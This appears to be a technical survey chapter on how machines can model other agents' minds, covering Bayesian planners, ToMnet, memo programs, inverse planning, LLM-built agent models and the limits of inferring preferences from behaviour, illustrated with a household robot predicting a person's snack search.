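$EU_m(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ according to the target's beliefs, which may differ from the modeller's. $\beta$ sets how reliably the target picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose finding the snack is worth 1 to Ann, an empty shelf is worth 0, and she is 90% sure that the snack is on the left. The planner gives her a 69% chance of opening the left door with $\beta = 1$ and a 98% chance with $\beta = 5$.

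If Ann visits a kitchen with twelve cupboards, the robot needs no new data about her and only has to put the new cupboards into the calculation.

The weak point is $\beta$, which assumes that Ann's mistakes are random and that she makes serious ones less often than minor ones. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Ann watches Bob move the snack to the right, is 90% sure it is still there, and opens the left door on her next seven visits out of habit. With $\beta = 5$, the model gives each of these choices a 1.8% chance, and all seven together less than one in a trillion. The robot will conclude that she has forgotten what she saw or wants something else from the left cupboard, and it may start reminding her of things she knows. A designer can add a term for habit, but people err systematically in many other ways, and the designer would have to anticipate each one.

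### Learning a vector from many agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to do without a hand-written theory. Their system, ToMnet, watched large numbers of artificial agents in small grid worlds and learned to predict them. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows clearly what a learned representation can recover. It has three neural networks, which train together:

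- The *character network* reads recordings of the target's past episodes, turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds the vectors up. The total represents what is stable about the target, such as its tastes.
- The *mental-state network* reads what the target has done so far in the current episode, together with the character vector, and produces a vector for the target's present state of mind.
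- The *prediction network* takes both vectors and the current state of the world. It predicts the target's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

Training pushes the networks only towards accurate predictions, for one agent after another, without specifying what the vectors should mean. The networks' weights therefore come to hold what the agents have in common, while the vectors hold what is particular to each.

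How well this works depends on the population. In the simplest experiment, each agent ignored its surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population nearly every agent had a single favourite action, and in another most agents mixed several. After training on 1,000 agents from one population, ToMnet came close to the best possible predictions for agents of that kind. If an agent has taken the same action on all $n$ occasions so far, the ideal probability that it does so again is

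$$\frac{n + \alpha}{n + 5\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.01 for the predictable population and 3 for the mixed one. After a single observation this gives 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. An observer that has only met predictable agents will therefore be far too confident about a mixed one. ToMnet did predict unfamiliar populations less well, but training on both kinds at once taught it to expect either.

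A harder experiment used 120 agents that had learned their behaviour by trial and error, and tested ToMnet on 120 others. Some agents were blind, some saw a five-by-five window but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Each preferred one of four objects. ToMnet predicted best with both the character network and the mental-state network, and it identified each agent's kind from past behaviour alone.

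Rabinowitz and colleagues at first found no order in the eight-number character vectors. After they added a penalty for storing information, ToMnet used two numbers for the kind of agent and two for its favourite object, and left the other four unused. It also sorted the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. One group explored by keeping a wall on its right, and the other kept it on its left. This discovery is probably the best argument for learning the representation, because someone writing a planner would have had to think of wall-following in advance.

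The design also lacks the four-part model's safeguard, which keeps facts the target can't see from affecting its predicted choice. ToMnet's prediction network receives the true state of the world, including whatever the target can't see, so it has to learn from examples to ignore the hidden parts. Rabinowitz and colleagues supplied such examples by sometimes swapping the objects around, often out of the agent's sight. Without examples of agents acting on outdated information, nothing in the architecture would have kept the objects' true positions from affecting the prediction.

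A household robot can't watch a thousand people develop their habits, and language models have largely replaced ToMnet for predicting people. They learn from text by millions of writers instead of from a population of training agents, and they use a description such as "forgetful, and out of the room at the time" instead of a learned vector. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang and Tong (2026) gave several systems 1,420 questions about how characters' beliefs, feelings and actions change over the course of a story. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose language model, answered 84.35% correctly without any component designed specifically for modelling minds. Learned vectors are now used mostly for artificial agents, whose behaviour nobody has described in words.

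### Borrowing the modeller's own decisions

The robot could predict what Ann will do by running the decision-making system it already has on her inputs. This would need neither a population of agents nor a hand-written theory.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built game-playing agents that do this. Each player has one neural network, which takes the state of the game, the player's own goal and a guess at the partner's goal, and returns the probability of each move. To improve its guess, the player does the following after each of the partner's moves:

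1. It runs the same network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped.
2. It compares the network's output with the move the partner actually made.
3. It adjusts the guessed goal, leaving the network's weights alone, so that the partner's move becomes more probable. It usually makes ten such adjustments.

In one of their games, two players collect coins on an eight-by-eight grid that holds four coins in each of three colours. Each player has its own colour, which the partner can't see. At the end, the two players' coins are pooled and the number in each colour is squared. Both players receive the sum of the squares for their own two colours, minus the square for the third. If they collect all eight coins in their own colours and none of the third, they each get $16 + 16 = 32$ points. If they collect three of each colour, they each get $9 + 9 - 9 = 9$. Players therefore benefit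 from discovering the partner's colour early. Players that modelled the partner on themselves clearly outscored players with no model of the partner, and also outscored players that had trained a separate network to predict the partner's moves.

The game suits the method unusually well because both players have the same abilities, learn the same task and see the whole board, so only their goals differ. To model Ann, the robot would also have to replace its own view of the kitchen with hers, which requires a perception function.

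In *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026), an agent has access to its own goals and beliefs, at least as vectors inside its network, so its past actions serve as data labelled with the goals and beliefs behind them. The agent learns to infer the goal and belief behind its own actions, and checks each inference by testing whether that goal and belief would produce the same actions. It then applies what it has learned to the actions of other agents.

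The tests used team battles in the video game StarCraft. On one of the harder maps, MetaMind won 80.4% of its battles, compared with 72.4% for a method that pooled information from all the agents during training and 46.1% for one whose agents passed messages to each other. The pooled-training method did slightly better than MetaMind on several easier maps. MetaMind's lead over it was much larger when Wang and colleagues replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. MetaMind then won 62.7% of its battles, and the pooled-training method won 25.9%. This is encouraging, but the new agents were trained with the same method as the ones they replaced, so they weren't very unfamiliar, and MetaMind had a little extra training to adjust to them.

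MetaMind also infers a target's belief only from the target's actions and estimated goal. It has no input for what the target could see, so it would have no evidence about Ann's belief until she moved, even if the robot had watched her leave the room before Bob touched the snack.

### When the target is different

Wang and colleagues prove a condition under which borrowing works. The modeller has a list of possible goals. For each one, it predicts what it would do next in the target's place and records how far the target's actual moves depart from this. Let $\delta$ be a bound on the total departure under the target's true goal, which arises only because the target and the modeller differ. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest distance between the record for the true goal and the record for any other goal. Choosing the goal with the smallest total departure gives the right answer whenever

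$$\delta < \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

The true goal's total is at most $\delta$, and any wrong goal's total is at least $\gamma - \delta$. If $\delta$ is less than half of $\gamma$, the true goal must have the smallest total. Otherwise, the modeller may still be right, but this is not guaranteed.

Watching for longer may not solve the problem, although a second theorem seems to imply that it would. The time required grows with the square of $\delta$, and $\delta$ itself grows while the modeller watches. If the target differs from the modeller by the same amount at every step, $\delta$ and the guaranteed part of $\gamma$ both grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a modeller that fails the condition at the start can keep failing it however long it watches.

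One of ToMnet's grid worlds illustrates such a failure. Most agents there lost 0.01 reward for each step, but a fifth of them lost 0.5, and no object was worth more than 1. Suppose a modeller that loses 0.01 per step sees an agent that loses 0.5 take an object three squares away and ignore another one ten squares away. Seven more steps would have lost the modeller only 0.07, so in the agent's place it would have taken the near object only if it liked that object best. It therefore predicts that the agent will cross the whole grid for the same object next time. But the agent would have lost 3.5 over those seven steps, and it will again take whatever is closest. ToMnet was trained on both kinds of agent, and after seeing a run like this it mostly predicted that the agent would take something nearby.

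### Simulation and theory in psychology

Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over which of these methods people use. According to the *theory-theory*, which Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended, people predict each other from a body of general knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. According to *simulation theory*, whose defenders include Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, people imagine themselves in the other person's position, let their own decision-making run, and attribute the outcome to the other person. A planner comes close to implementing the theory-theory in code, and Raileanu and colleagues cite Gordon and Goldman as an inspiration for their method.

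Simulation explains how people can predict decisions without being able to describe how those decisions are made. It also explains why people often assume that others share their knowledge and tastes. But a simulation needs the right inputs. Before Bob can imagine being Ann, he has to work out that she didn't see him move the snack, and this seems to require some general knowledge of how seeing leads to knowing.

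The theory-theory works better when the agent being predicted is unlike the predictor. But as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to explain how one finite theory could cover every social situation, and how a child could get from an early version of it to an adult one.

An engineer can use both. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes a model of others that starts as a simulation of the modeller and changes as feedback shows which predictions were wrong. The paper gives no test results, but starting this way makes sense for a delivery robot that meets another robot of the same make. It helps the household robot less with Ann. The robot has never been hungry or tired, so its own decision system is a poor first guess at hers.

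### Writing minds as programs

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, introduced memo, a language for writing models of agents that reason about one another. It is the working example behind the proposal that a theory of mind is a small special-purpose language. Ann's story takes a few lines, in which the marks # introduce comments:

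```
# Bob really puts the snack on the right
bob: chooses(shelf in Shelves, wpp=is_right(shelf))

# What Ann takes Bob to have done
ann: thinks[
    bob: chooses(shelf in Shelves, wpp=is_left(shelf))
]

# Ann picks a door, and finding the snack is worth 3 to her
ann: chooses(door in Shelves, wpp=exp(E[3 if door == bob.shelf else 0]))

# How likely is she to open the left door?
return Pr[ann.door == {Left}]
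```

"wpp" means "with probability proportional to", and "E" takes an expected value. The programmer defines the list of shelves and the functions "is_left" and "is_right" separately, in Python. In Ann's choice, "bob.shelf" refers to the shelf she thinks Bob used, because memo keeps her version of events separate from the real one. The left door therefore has a weight of $e^3$, or about 20, compared with 1 for the right door, and the program returns about 95%.

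"Knows" and "observes" cover most other cases. "Knows" gives an agent a true piece of information directly, and "observes" updates the agent's beliefs with something it has seen. "Thinks" blocks can also be nested to represent beliefs about beliefs.

The compiler, which checks a program before running it, rejects several kinds of incoherent model. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum give the main rule in *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*: an agent can base a choice only on something it knows. If the programmer deletes the "thinks" block, memo reports an error because Ann would have to read Bob's mind to use his choice. If the programmer keeps the block but deletes the "E", memo also reports an error because Ann would be acting on the position itself instead of her expectation of it, which Chandra and colleagues call clairvoyance. The same rule would catch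 the slip in Liu and colleagues' formula for choice, which let the physical environment influence an action directly.

Such mistakes are easy to make in a more general language. Chandra and colleagues describe a model in WebPPL, a general language for probabilistic programs, in which Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will choose. If there are two bars and Ali is equally likely to go to either, Zoe has a 50% chance of meeting him whichever she picks. But the WebPPL program, written in the obvious way with a value of 10 on meeting him, gives a chance of more than 99.99%. WebPPL has random variables but doesn't record whose choice each one is, so in the program Zoe's wish to meet Ali affects where he goes as well as where she goes.

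Models written in memo can also take a third as many lines of code and in some cases run 3,000 times faster, according to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*. Another advantage is that memo separates psychology from everything else. Chandra and colleagues discuss an earlier planner that modelled a hungry student looking for a food truck. It matched people's judgements of the student very well, but its code mixed rules about belief with rules about brick walls and parking spots. In memo, the rules about belief are in the compiler, which stays the same for every model.

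But a memo program is usually still a planner, and the "exp" in Ann's choice builds in the same assumption about random mistakes as $\beta$. The compiler checks only that a model is coherent. It would accept a program in which Ann wants to eat cat food, or one that leaves out the window through which she watched Bob. In an unfamiliar house, a language model would presumably have to write the program, and the compiler would not catch its errors about what to include.

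### How much of a mind to include

Whichever form the designer picks, they must also decide what the mental state contains. Fung and colleagues list beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions. They want their mental world models for uses such as tutoring, where a pair of smart glasses would have to track what a student has misunderstood in a maths problem. Liu and colleagues add memory, moral values and "introspective observations", meaning an agent's awareness of its own beliefs and feelings. They also count recalling something as a kind of action. Chandra and colleagues include attention and perception in a full theory of other minds, but expect modellers to leave out whatever a given situation doesn't require.

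Wang and Tong's system goes much further, scoring a person on 40 mental factors after every event and letting old moods fade gradually. The effect of an event of importance $\theta$, between 0 and 1, fades over a timescale of $3 + 57\theta$ days. After a month, a squabble of importance 0.1 keeps about 3% of its original weight, and a serious quarrel of importance 0.9 keeps about 58%. The full system answered 96.48% of the story questions correctly, 12 points more than Gemini-3.8-Flash. But it also considers several interpretations of each event and keeps track of past biases, so we can't tell from this comparison whether 40 factors are better than five.

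A simpler rule is that a predictor needs a component in the target's mental state if two histories can match in every other component, differ in this one, and lead the target to act differently. Baltieri and colleagues use the same rule to decide when two histories count as the same for an agent, but here it is applied to one component at a time. ToMnet's vectors followed this rule closely. Four numbers were enough for its whole population of agents, and for blind agents it stored nothing about their favourite object, since an agent that can't see objects behaves the same whichever one it prefers.

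By this standard, the model of Ann needs beliefs and goals, because changing either can change which door she goes to. It also needs an intention once she has settled on a plan and would stick to it even if a slightly better option turned up. For example, if she has put on her coat to go to the shop, she may leave without checking the cupboard again. The update rule already covers her memory, and attention belongs in the perception function. If Ann is in the room but looking at her phone while Bob moves the snack, a robot that assumes she saw the move because she was present will predict the wrong door.

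It is harder to decide where emotions belong in the model. Many of their effects on behaviour can be represented as a temporary change in goals or in $\beta$, as when Ann is angry with Bob and avoids any cupboard near him. A model that only predicts which doors Ann opens probably doesn't need a separate list of feelings, but a robot that has to comfort her does, because it has to predict how she feels. Introspective observations add little in either case, since the robot can only infer Ann's from what she says and does.

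The published models are a rough guide to how much of another agent's mind a model usually needs to represent. In 24 memo models, Chandra and colleagues counted 87 uses of "knows" and 43 of "thinks". They also describe a smaller version of memo without "thinks" and "observes". It can't express a false belief, but it would still be enough to model most of an ordinary day in Ann's kitchen. They suggest it as a first sketch of how a three-year-old understands other people.

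For a robot that lives with one family, the best choice is probably a planner with a handful of learned numbers for each person's tastes, forgetfulness and habits. Other situations favour other representations:

| Situation | Representation | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Little data on the target, many new situations | Explicit planner | The target makes regular mistakes that the planner treats as random |
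| Many similar agents to learn from, no good theory of them | Learned vector | The target comes from a different population |
| Target with much the same design and training as the modeller | Modeller's own decision system | The target has different costs, senses or knowledge |
| Several agents who know different things, and reasoning that people must check | Program in memo | The program leaves out a relevant fact |
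| People in everyday situations that words describe well | Language model | Predictions shift with irrelevant details of the wording |

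## Inferring what an agent sees, believes and wants

The household robot has a planner for Ann that works out her actions from her beliefs and goals. The robot has to infer those beliefs and goals from what it can observe, which is the kitchen and what she does there. The usual method is *inverse planning*, which works back from actions to the mental states that would have made them sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. The method works the same way whether the inferred states are real or only useful summaries.

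### Running a planner backwards

The method has four steps:

1. List the mental states the target might be in, each a combination of beliefs and a goal, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each mental state, plan forward, working out the expected utility of every available action for someone in that state.
3. Turn the expected utilities into action probabilities with the explicit planner's formula, called a *softmax*, in which $\beta$ sets how reliably the target picks the best action.
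4. When the target acts, multiply each state's prior probability by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

Suppose the left cupboard also holds a cup, and Ann knows it does. She wants either the snack or the cup, and the robot gives each a prior probability of 50%. Finding what she wants is worth 1 to her, opening the wrong door is worth 0, and $\beta$ is 2. She therefore opens the door she prefers with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. Ann then opens the left door.

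If she wants the cup, the chance of this was 88%. If she wants the snack, it was 88% if she thinks the snack is on the left and 12% if she thinks it is on the right. A robot with no idea which she thinks has to average the two, which gives 50%. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{cup} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.50} = 0.64$$

The answer changes a great deal if the robot knows something about what Ann saw:

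| What the robot knows | Chance she thinks the snack is on the left | Chance she opens the left door if she wants the snack | Chance she wants the cup, after she opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about what she saw | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| She probably (95%) watched Bob move the snack to the right | 5% | 16% | 85% |
| She was probably (95%) out of the room | 95% | 84% | 51% |

If Ann watched the move, opening the left door is good evidence that she wants the cup. If she was out, it is almost no evidence, because she would have opened that door for either. Her movements are identical in the two cases, so a robot without a perception function can't tell them apart.

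The 95% in the table is the robot's confidence about Ann, not Ann's own confidence. If Ann herself were 95% sure that the snack was on the right, and wanted it, she would open the left door 14% of the time instead of 16%. The difference is larger when she chooses more reliably. With $\beta = 5$, the figures are 1% and 6%.

The same calculation updates the robot's estimate of her beliefs. In the first row, the chance that she thinks the snack is on the left also rises from 50% to 64%. That chance now depends on what she wanted. It rises to 88% if the robot learns that she wanted the snack, and returns to 50% if it learns that she wanted the cup.

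Suppose Ann then looks at the shelf, leaves the cup where it is and shuts the door. Someone who wanted the cup would do this only 12% of the time, so the chance that she wants it drops from 64% to 19%. The chance that she had expected to find the snack there rises to 81%. The snack wasn't in the cupboard, so the robot has inferred that she probably had a false belief, from seeing her open the door and shut it without taking the cup.

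Written out in full, the inference uses every part of the mind model. With $b_0$ for the target's old belief, $o$ for what it observed, $b$ for its new belief, $g$ for its goal, $a$ for its action and $s$ for the state of the world,

$$P(b_0, o, b, g \mid a, s) \propto P(b_0, g)\; O(o \mid s)\; P(b \mid b_0, o)\; \pi(a \mid b, g)$$

The factors are the prior, the perception function, the belief update and the choice rule. The amount of calculation grows quickly. Ten possible goals and twelve possible places for the snack make 120 mental states, and the robot has to plan separately for each.

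### The food-truck study

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people draw the conclusions that this calculation predicts. In their animations, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. In one animation the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers mostly conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

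The first experiment used 78 animations that varied the trucks present, the layout, the starting point and the path. Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he initially believed about the hidden spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with their model's output on 73 of the animations, leaving out five in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent. In a second experiment, 176 participants couldn't see where three food carts were and had to work it out from the path of someone who could.

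They ran the same comparisons for three simpler models. The table gives the correlations with people's judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | What he likes | What he believed | Where the hidden carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
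| No mental states, only cues such as moving towards a truck | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at inferring desires. This fits the example of Ann, where a robot that is wrong about what she saw will also be wrong about what she wants.

Two of the full model's figures are less impressive than they look. The animations fall into seven types, and people's ratings of what the student liked hardly varied within a type. The model didn't predict the variation that remained, so its 0.91 comes from getting seven broad patterns right. On beliefs, it did no better than the simple motion cues. But the cues had to be fitted separately to each kind of rating and did badly on the hidden carts, while the same planner handled all three tasks. The hidden-cart results are probably the best evidence that people do something like inverse planning. They also suggest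 a use for inverse planning, since a robot that can't see into a cupboard can learn what is there by watching someone who can.

All these correlations are between the model's inferences and people's judgements. The student is a triangle on a screen, so he has no real beliefs to compare the inferences with. Baker and colleagues accept that people may expect others to be more rational than they really are. If so, a model that matches people's judgements will reproduce that error.

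### Getting a language model to build the planner

Baker and colleagues wrote their planner by hand for students and food trucks. Chandra and colleagues point out that researchers have built every such model for a particular agent doing a particular task. Two systems from 2025 use language models to build such models, and both were tested on the food-truck task.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system that takes a written description of a situation and a series of images. A language model turns the description into code for two models. The environment model covers the objects and what each action does. The agent model covers the agent's possible goals and beliefs, how much effort each action takes and what the agent can see. The language model also reads the images, one grid square at a time. An ordinary program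 then does the inverse planning. LIRAS keeps the two models separate but builds both anew for each situation.

Written descriptions can supply facts that images don't show. In an example from Ying and colleagues, someone mentions that a friend gets hungry around midnight and keeps chocolate on the top pantry shelf. An observer who knows this and glimpses a figure fumbling around a dark kitchen will understand much more of what they see.

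People and LIRAS judged which of several gems a player was trying to reach in mazes where the player collects keys to open doors. In one version each key opened a single door, and in another a key could open every door of its colour. In one example, the player made the same moves in both versions. With single-use keys, people thought the player was after gem B. With reusable keys, they thought gem A was about equally likely, because the key the player was heading for would now open the way to both. LIRAS's judgements changed in the same way. Over all the mazes with reusable keys, its correlation with people's judgements was 0.75, compared with 0.52 for OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model that was given the same material. On two other versions, o3 did slightly better than LIRAS.

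Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, concentrate on how much of a mind to include. Their system starts with the smallest model that could answer the question and adds beliefs, goals, observations or earlier moments only while the answer remains uncertain. It scores each model $M$ by

$$-H - \alpha\,|M|$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty), $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is the price of each. In one test story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor then makes a cappuccino. AutoToM's first model considers only the last moment and gives 50% to each kind of milk, so $H$ is 1 bit. After adding the earlier moment and more variables, it gives 90% to Noor believing the milk is oat, and $H$ falls to 0.47 bits. The risk is that the score rewards confidence whether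 or not the answer is right. A model that leaves out something important, but gives a definite answer, will be accepted without further checks.

AutoToM averaged 82.4% on five sets of questions about mental states. GPT-4o, the language model it runs on, averaged 63.4% on its own, and the best reasoning model in the comparison averaged 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tested AutoToM in a simulated home, where a helper had to guess another agent's goal and help it reach that goal. Tasks were completed 27.7% faster when the helper used AutoToM's guesses and 6.8% faster when it used GPT-4o's, barely more than the 6.3% from random guesses.

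On the food trucks, the correlations with people's judgements were:

| Method | What he likes | What he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner written by hand | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| AutoToM | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| LIRAS | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| o3, from images | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, from captions | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| LIRAS without the inverse-planning program | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because AutoToM worked from written captions and LIRAS from images. The last row is the most informative, because there the language model had the same symbolic models of the world and the student as the full system but had to draw the conclusions itself. It did very badly, so its difficulty was with the inference and not only with reading the images.

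Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that this difficulty arises when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. In a simpler task where the agent could see everything, the judgements of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.93 for AutoToM. In the food-truck task, where the student could see only part of the campus, o3-mini's correlations were 0.52 for desires and 0.03 for beliefs. The language models in both papers are now old, and newer ones have probably closed some of the gap.

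Neither system is ready for use in a real kitchen. LIRAS needs a world laid out as a grid, and someone has to specify even obvious rules, such as that people can't walk through buildings. AutoToM needs a separate process to turn camera footage into text. When Ying and colleagues used vision models for this, the descriptions were too inaccurate for AutoToM to reason from.

### Goals and irrationality

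All of these systems assume that the target is roughly rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without some such assumption, behaviour reveals nothing about goals. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. If an observer knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, any pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$ is a possible explanation of that person's behaviour.

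Every reward function passes this test with some planner. If Ann always goes to the snack, she may like snacks and be good at getting them, or she may hate snacks and be terrible at avoiding them. The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- $(p_\pi,\, 0)$. Ann wants nothing. Her planner produces the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.
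- $(p_g,\, R_\pi)$. Ann wants to do exactly what she does. $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action she in fact takes in each situation and 0 to all others, and the greedy planner $p_g$ picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- $(-p_g,\, -R_\pi)$. Ann dislikes everything she does, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

The argument that they are simple is short. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces something. Anyone who has a correct explanation $(p, R)$ can get the policy by applying $p$ to $R$, which takes very little extra code, and can then build any of the three absurd explanations from the policy with a few more lines. So for every correct explanation,

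$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant, and the same holds for the other two. None of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation there is. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make anything short.)

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how biased Ann is and in what circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for things, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include many details of this kind, and people disagree about which of them count as mistakes. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. The proof shows only that the absurd explanations are simple, and that one more, $(-p, -R)$, is almost exactly as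 simple as the truth. This explanation reverses both the true planner and the true reward, and so produces the same behaviour.

The planner in $(p_\pi, 0)$ doesn't have to contain a list of everything Ann does. Its shortest program may well include a routine for finding the way to the snack, which counts as a reflex under this explanation. This is consistent with the earlier point that "she wants the snack and thinks it is where she last saw it" is much shorter than such a list. A preference for simplicity can lead an observer to the routine, but it doesn't determine which part of the routine to call a goal.

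A robot that only has to predict which door Ann opens can ignore the problem, because all these explanations predict the same doors. The problem matters once the robot tries to help. If Ann keeps going to the old cupboard by mistake, the robot should tell her where the snack is, but if she goes there because she wants to, it should leave her alone. A robot that accepted $(-p, -R)$ would infer that she wants to avoid food and would start hiding it from her.

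### Beliefs and goals

Beliefs and goals can also stand in for each other, even if the target is perfectly rational. The expected utility of an action is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s b(s)\, u(a, s)$$

where $b(s)$ is how likely the target thinks state $s$ is, and $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that state. Only the product of the two matters. If the modeller doubles the belief in one state and halves the value of everything that could happen there, the target's choices stay the same.

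For example, suppose Ann is 90% sure that the snack is on the left, and finding it is worth 1 to her on either side. Opening the left door is then worth 0.9 and opening the right one 0.1. Now suppose she thinks the two sides are equally likely, but the right door is so stiff that a snack from that side is worth only 0.2 to her, while one from the left is worth 1.8. Opening the left door is again worth 0.9 and opening the right one 0.1, so she will behave the same way.

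The robot can infer beliefs somewhat more easily than goals, because it can often observe what caused a belief. It saw Ann put the snack on the left and saw her leave before Bob moved it. Goals have fewer visible causes, although the time since her last meal is one. But to infer Ann's beliefs from what she saw, the robot must assume something about how she forms them. If she looks straight at the snack and then goes to the wrong cupboard, she may have forgotten where it is, or she may not want it.

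### Assumptions, more data and asking

If two explanations give every action the same probability, observing an agent for longer can't show which is right. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between them stay the same as in the prior. The prior therefore needs assumptions beyond simplicity to favour sensible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share some, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

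The most common assumption is that the target usually picks good actions and makes random mistakes, as in the softmax. This rules out the Ann who wants nothing and the one who always picks what she likes least, but not the Ann who wants to do exactly what she does, since she is perfectly rational. Excluding her requires a further assumption about goals, for example that people care about outcomes such as having the snack and not about the movements that lead to them. Both assumptions are often safe in a kitchen, but the first fails when someone keeps making the same mistake, as Ann did when she kept opening the old cupboard out of habit. Some researchers therefore infer preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, but this works only for biases they have thought to include.

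Observing Ann in more situations helps resolve ordinary ambiguity about her goals. To find out whether she wants the snack or the cup, the robot can wait for a day when they are in different cupboards and she knows it. More data doesn't help separate her goals from her irrationality, because the impossibility result already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Knowing some of her goals independently can help a lot, though. When Ann is laying the table for four, the robot knows her goal and can count how often she goes to the wrong drawer first. It can then allow for the same rate of mistakes when it doesn't know her goal. This assumes that she plans in the same way in both cases, which is a much weaker assumption than that she is rational.

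The robot could also ask Ann what she wants. If she says that she is getting the cup, and such remarks are true 95% of the time, the chance that she wants it rises from 64% to 97%, which is far more than the robot learned from the door. In principle, reports have the same problem as other behavior, because speaking is also an action, and an Ann with reversed goals and a reversed planner would say the same words. Reports may also be unreliable in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which people were partly blind to their own biases. Few of these doubts apply to a question about a cup, but they matter more when the robot asks what Ann wants from her career.

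Facial expressions are also evidence. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018), participants could infer what people had wanted from their emotional reactions to an outcome, whether or not those people had expected or caused it. If Ann's face falls when she sees the shelf, she was probably hoping for the snack. Her expression may be especially useful because she didn't plan it, so interpreting it depends less on assumptions about how she plans.

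### Changing the world and watching the response

The robot, or an experimenter, can also change the situation deliberately. Suppose Bob tells Ann, truthfully, that with probability $q$ he will make sure the snack is on the right, and that otherwise he will leave it where it is. If she thinks it is now on the left with probability $p$, she will find it there with probability $(1-q)p$. She should switch to the right-hand door once this falls below one half. If she switches at $q = 0.375$, then

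$$p = \frac{1}{2(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.625} = 0.8$$

Bob has measured how strongly she believes something without asking her about it.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a very general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent makes a decision in a world of variables that affect one another. An experimenter can change any variable directly, and can mix several changes in any proportions, as Bob does. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, then for almost all decision problems the experimenter can use the points at which its decision switches to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility. This model specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small losses its error grows in proportion to the utility that the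 agent loses. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents relied on the same kind of experiment, but only to check whether a system adapts to such changes.

The theorem assumes that the experimenter already knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the world. The first assumption matters because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same choices. Ann would also switch at $q = 0.375$ if she thought the snack was equally likely to be on either side but valued it 2.2 times as much on the left. Bob can tell the two explanations apart with another experiment, in which he places the snack himself and tells Ann that it will be on the left with probability $r$, so her earlier beliefs no longer matter. If she values the snack equally on both sides, she changes doors at $r = 0.5$, and if she values it 2.2 times as much on the left,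 she changes at about 0.31.

Interventions can therefore separate beliefs from goals, at least for someone who trusts the announcements and then does what she thinks is best. They can't separate goals from irrationality, because an Ann with reversed goals and a reversed planner would change doors at the same points.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents with false beliefs, because they would do badly in some of the altered worlds. An agent that does well after every change must have an accurate model of the world, so the theorem recovers the true causal model. Bob's experiment would still work if Ann were wrong about the snack, because it relies only on her acting sensibly given what she believes. But there is no general proof that such experiments recover a mistaken agent's model.

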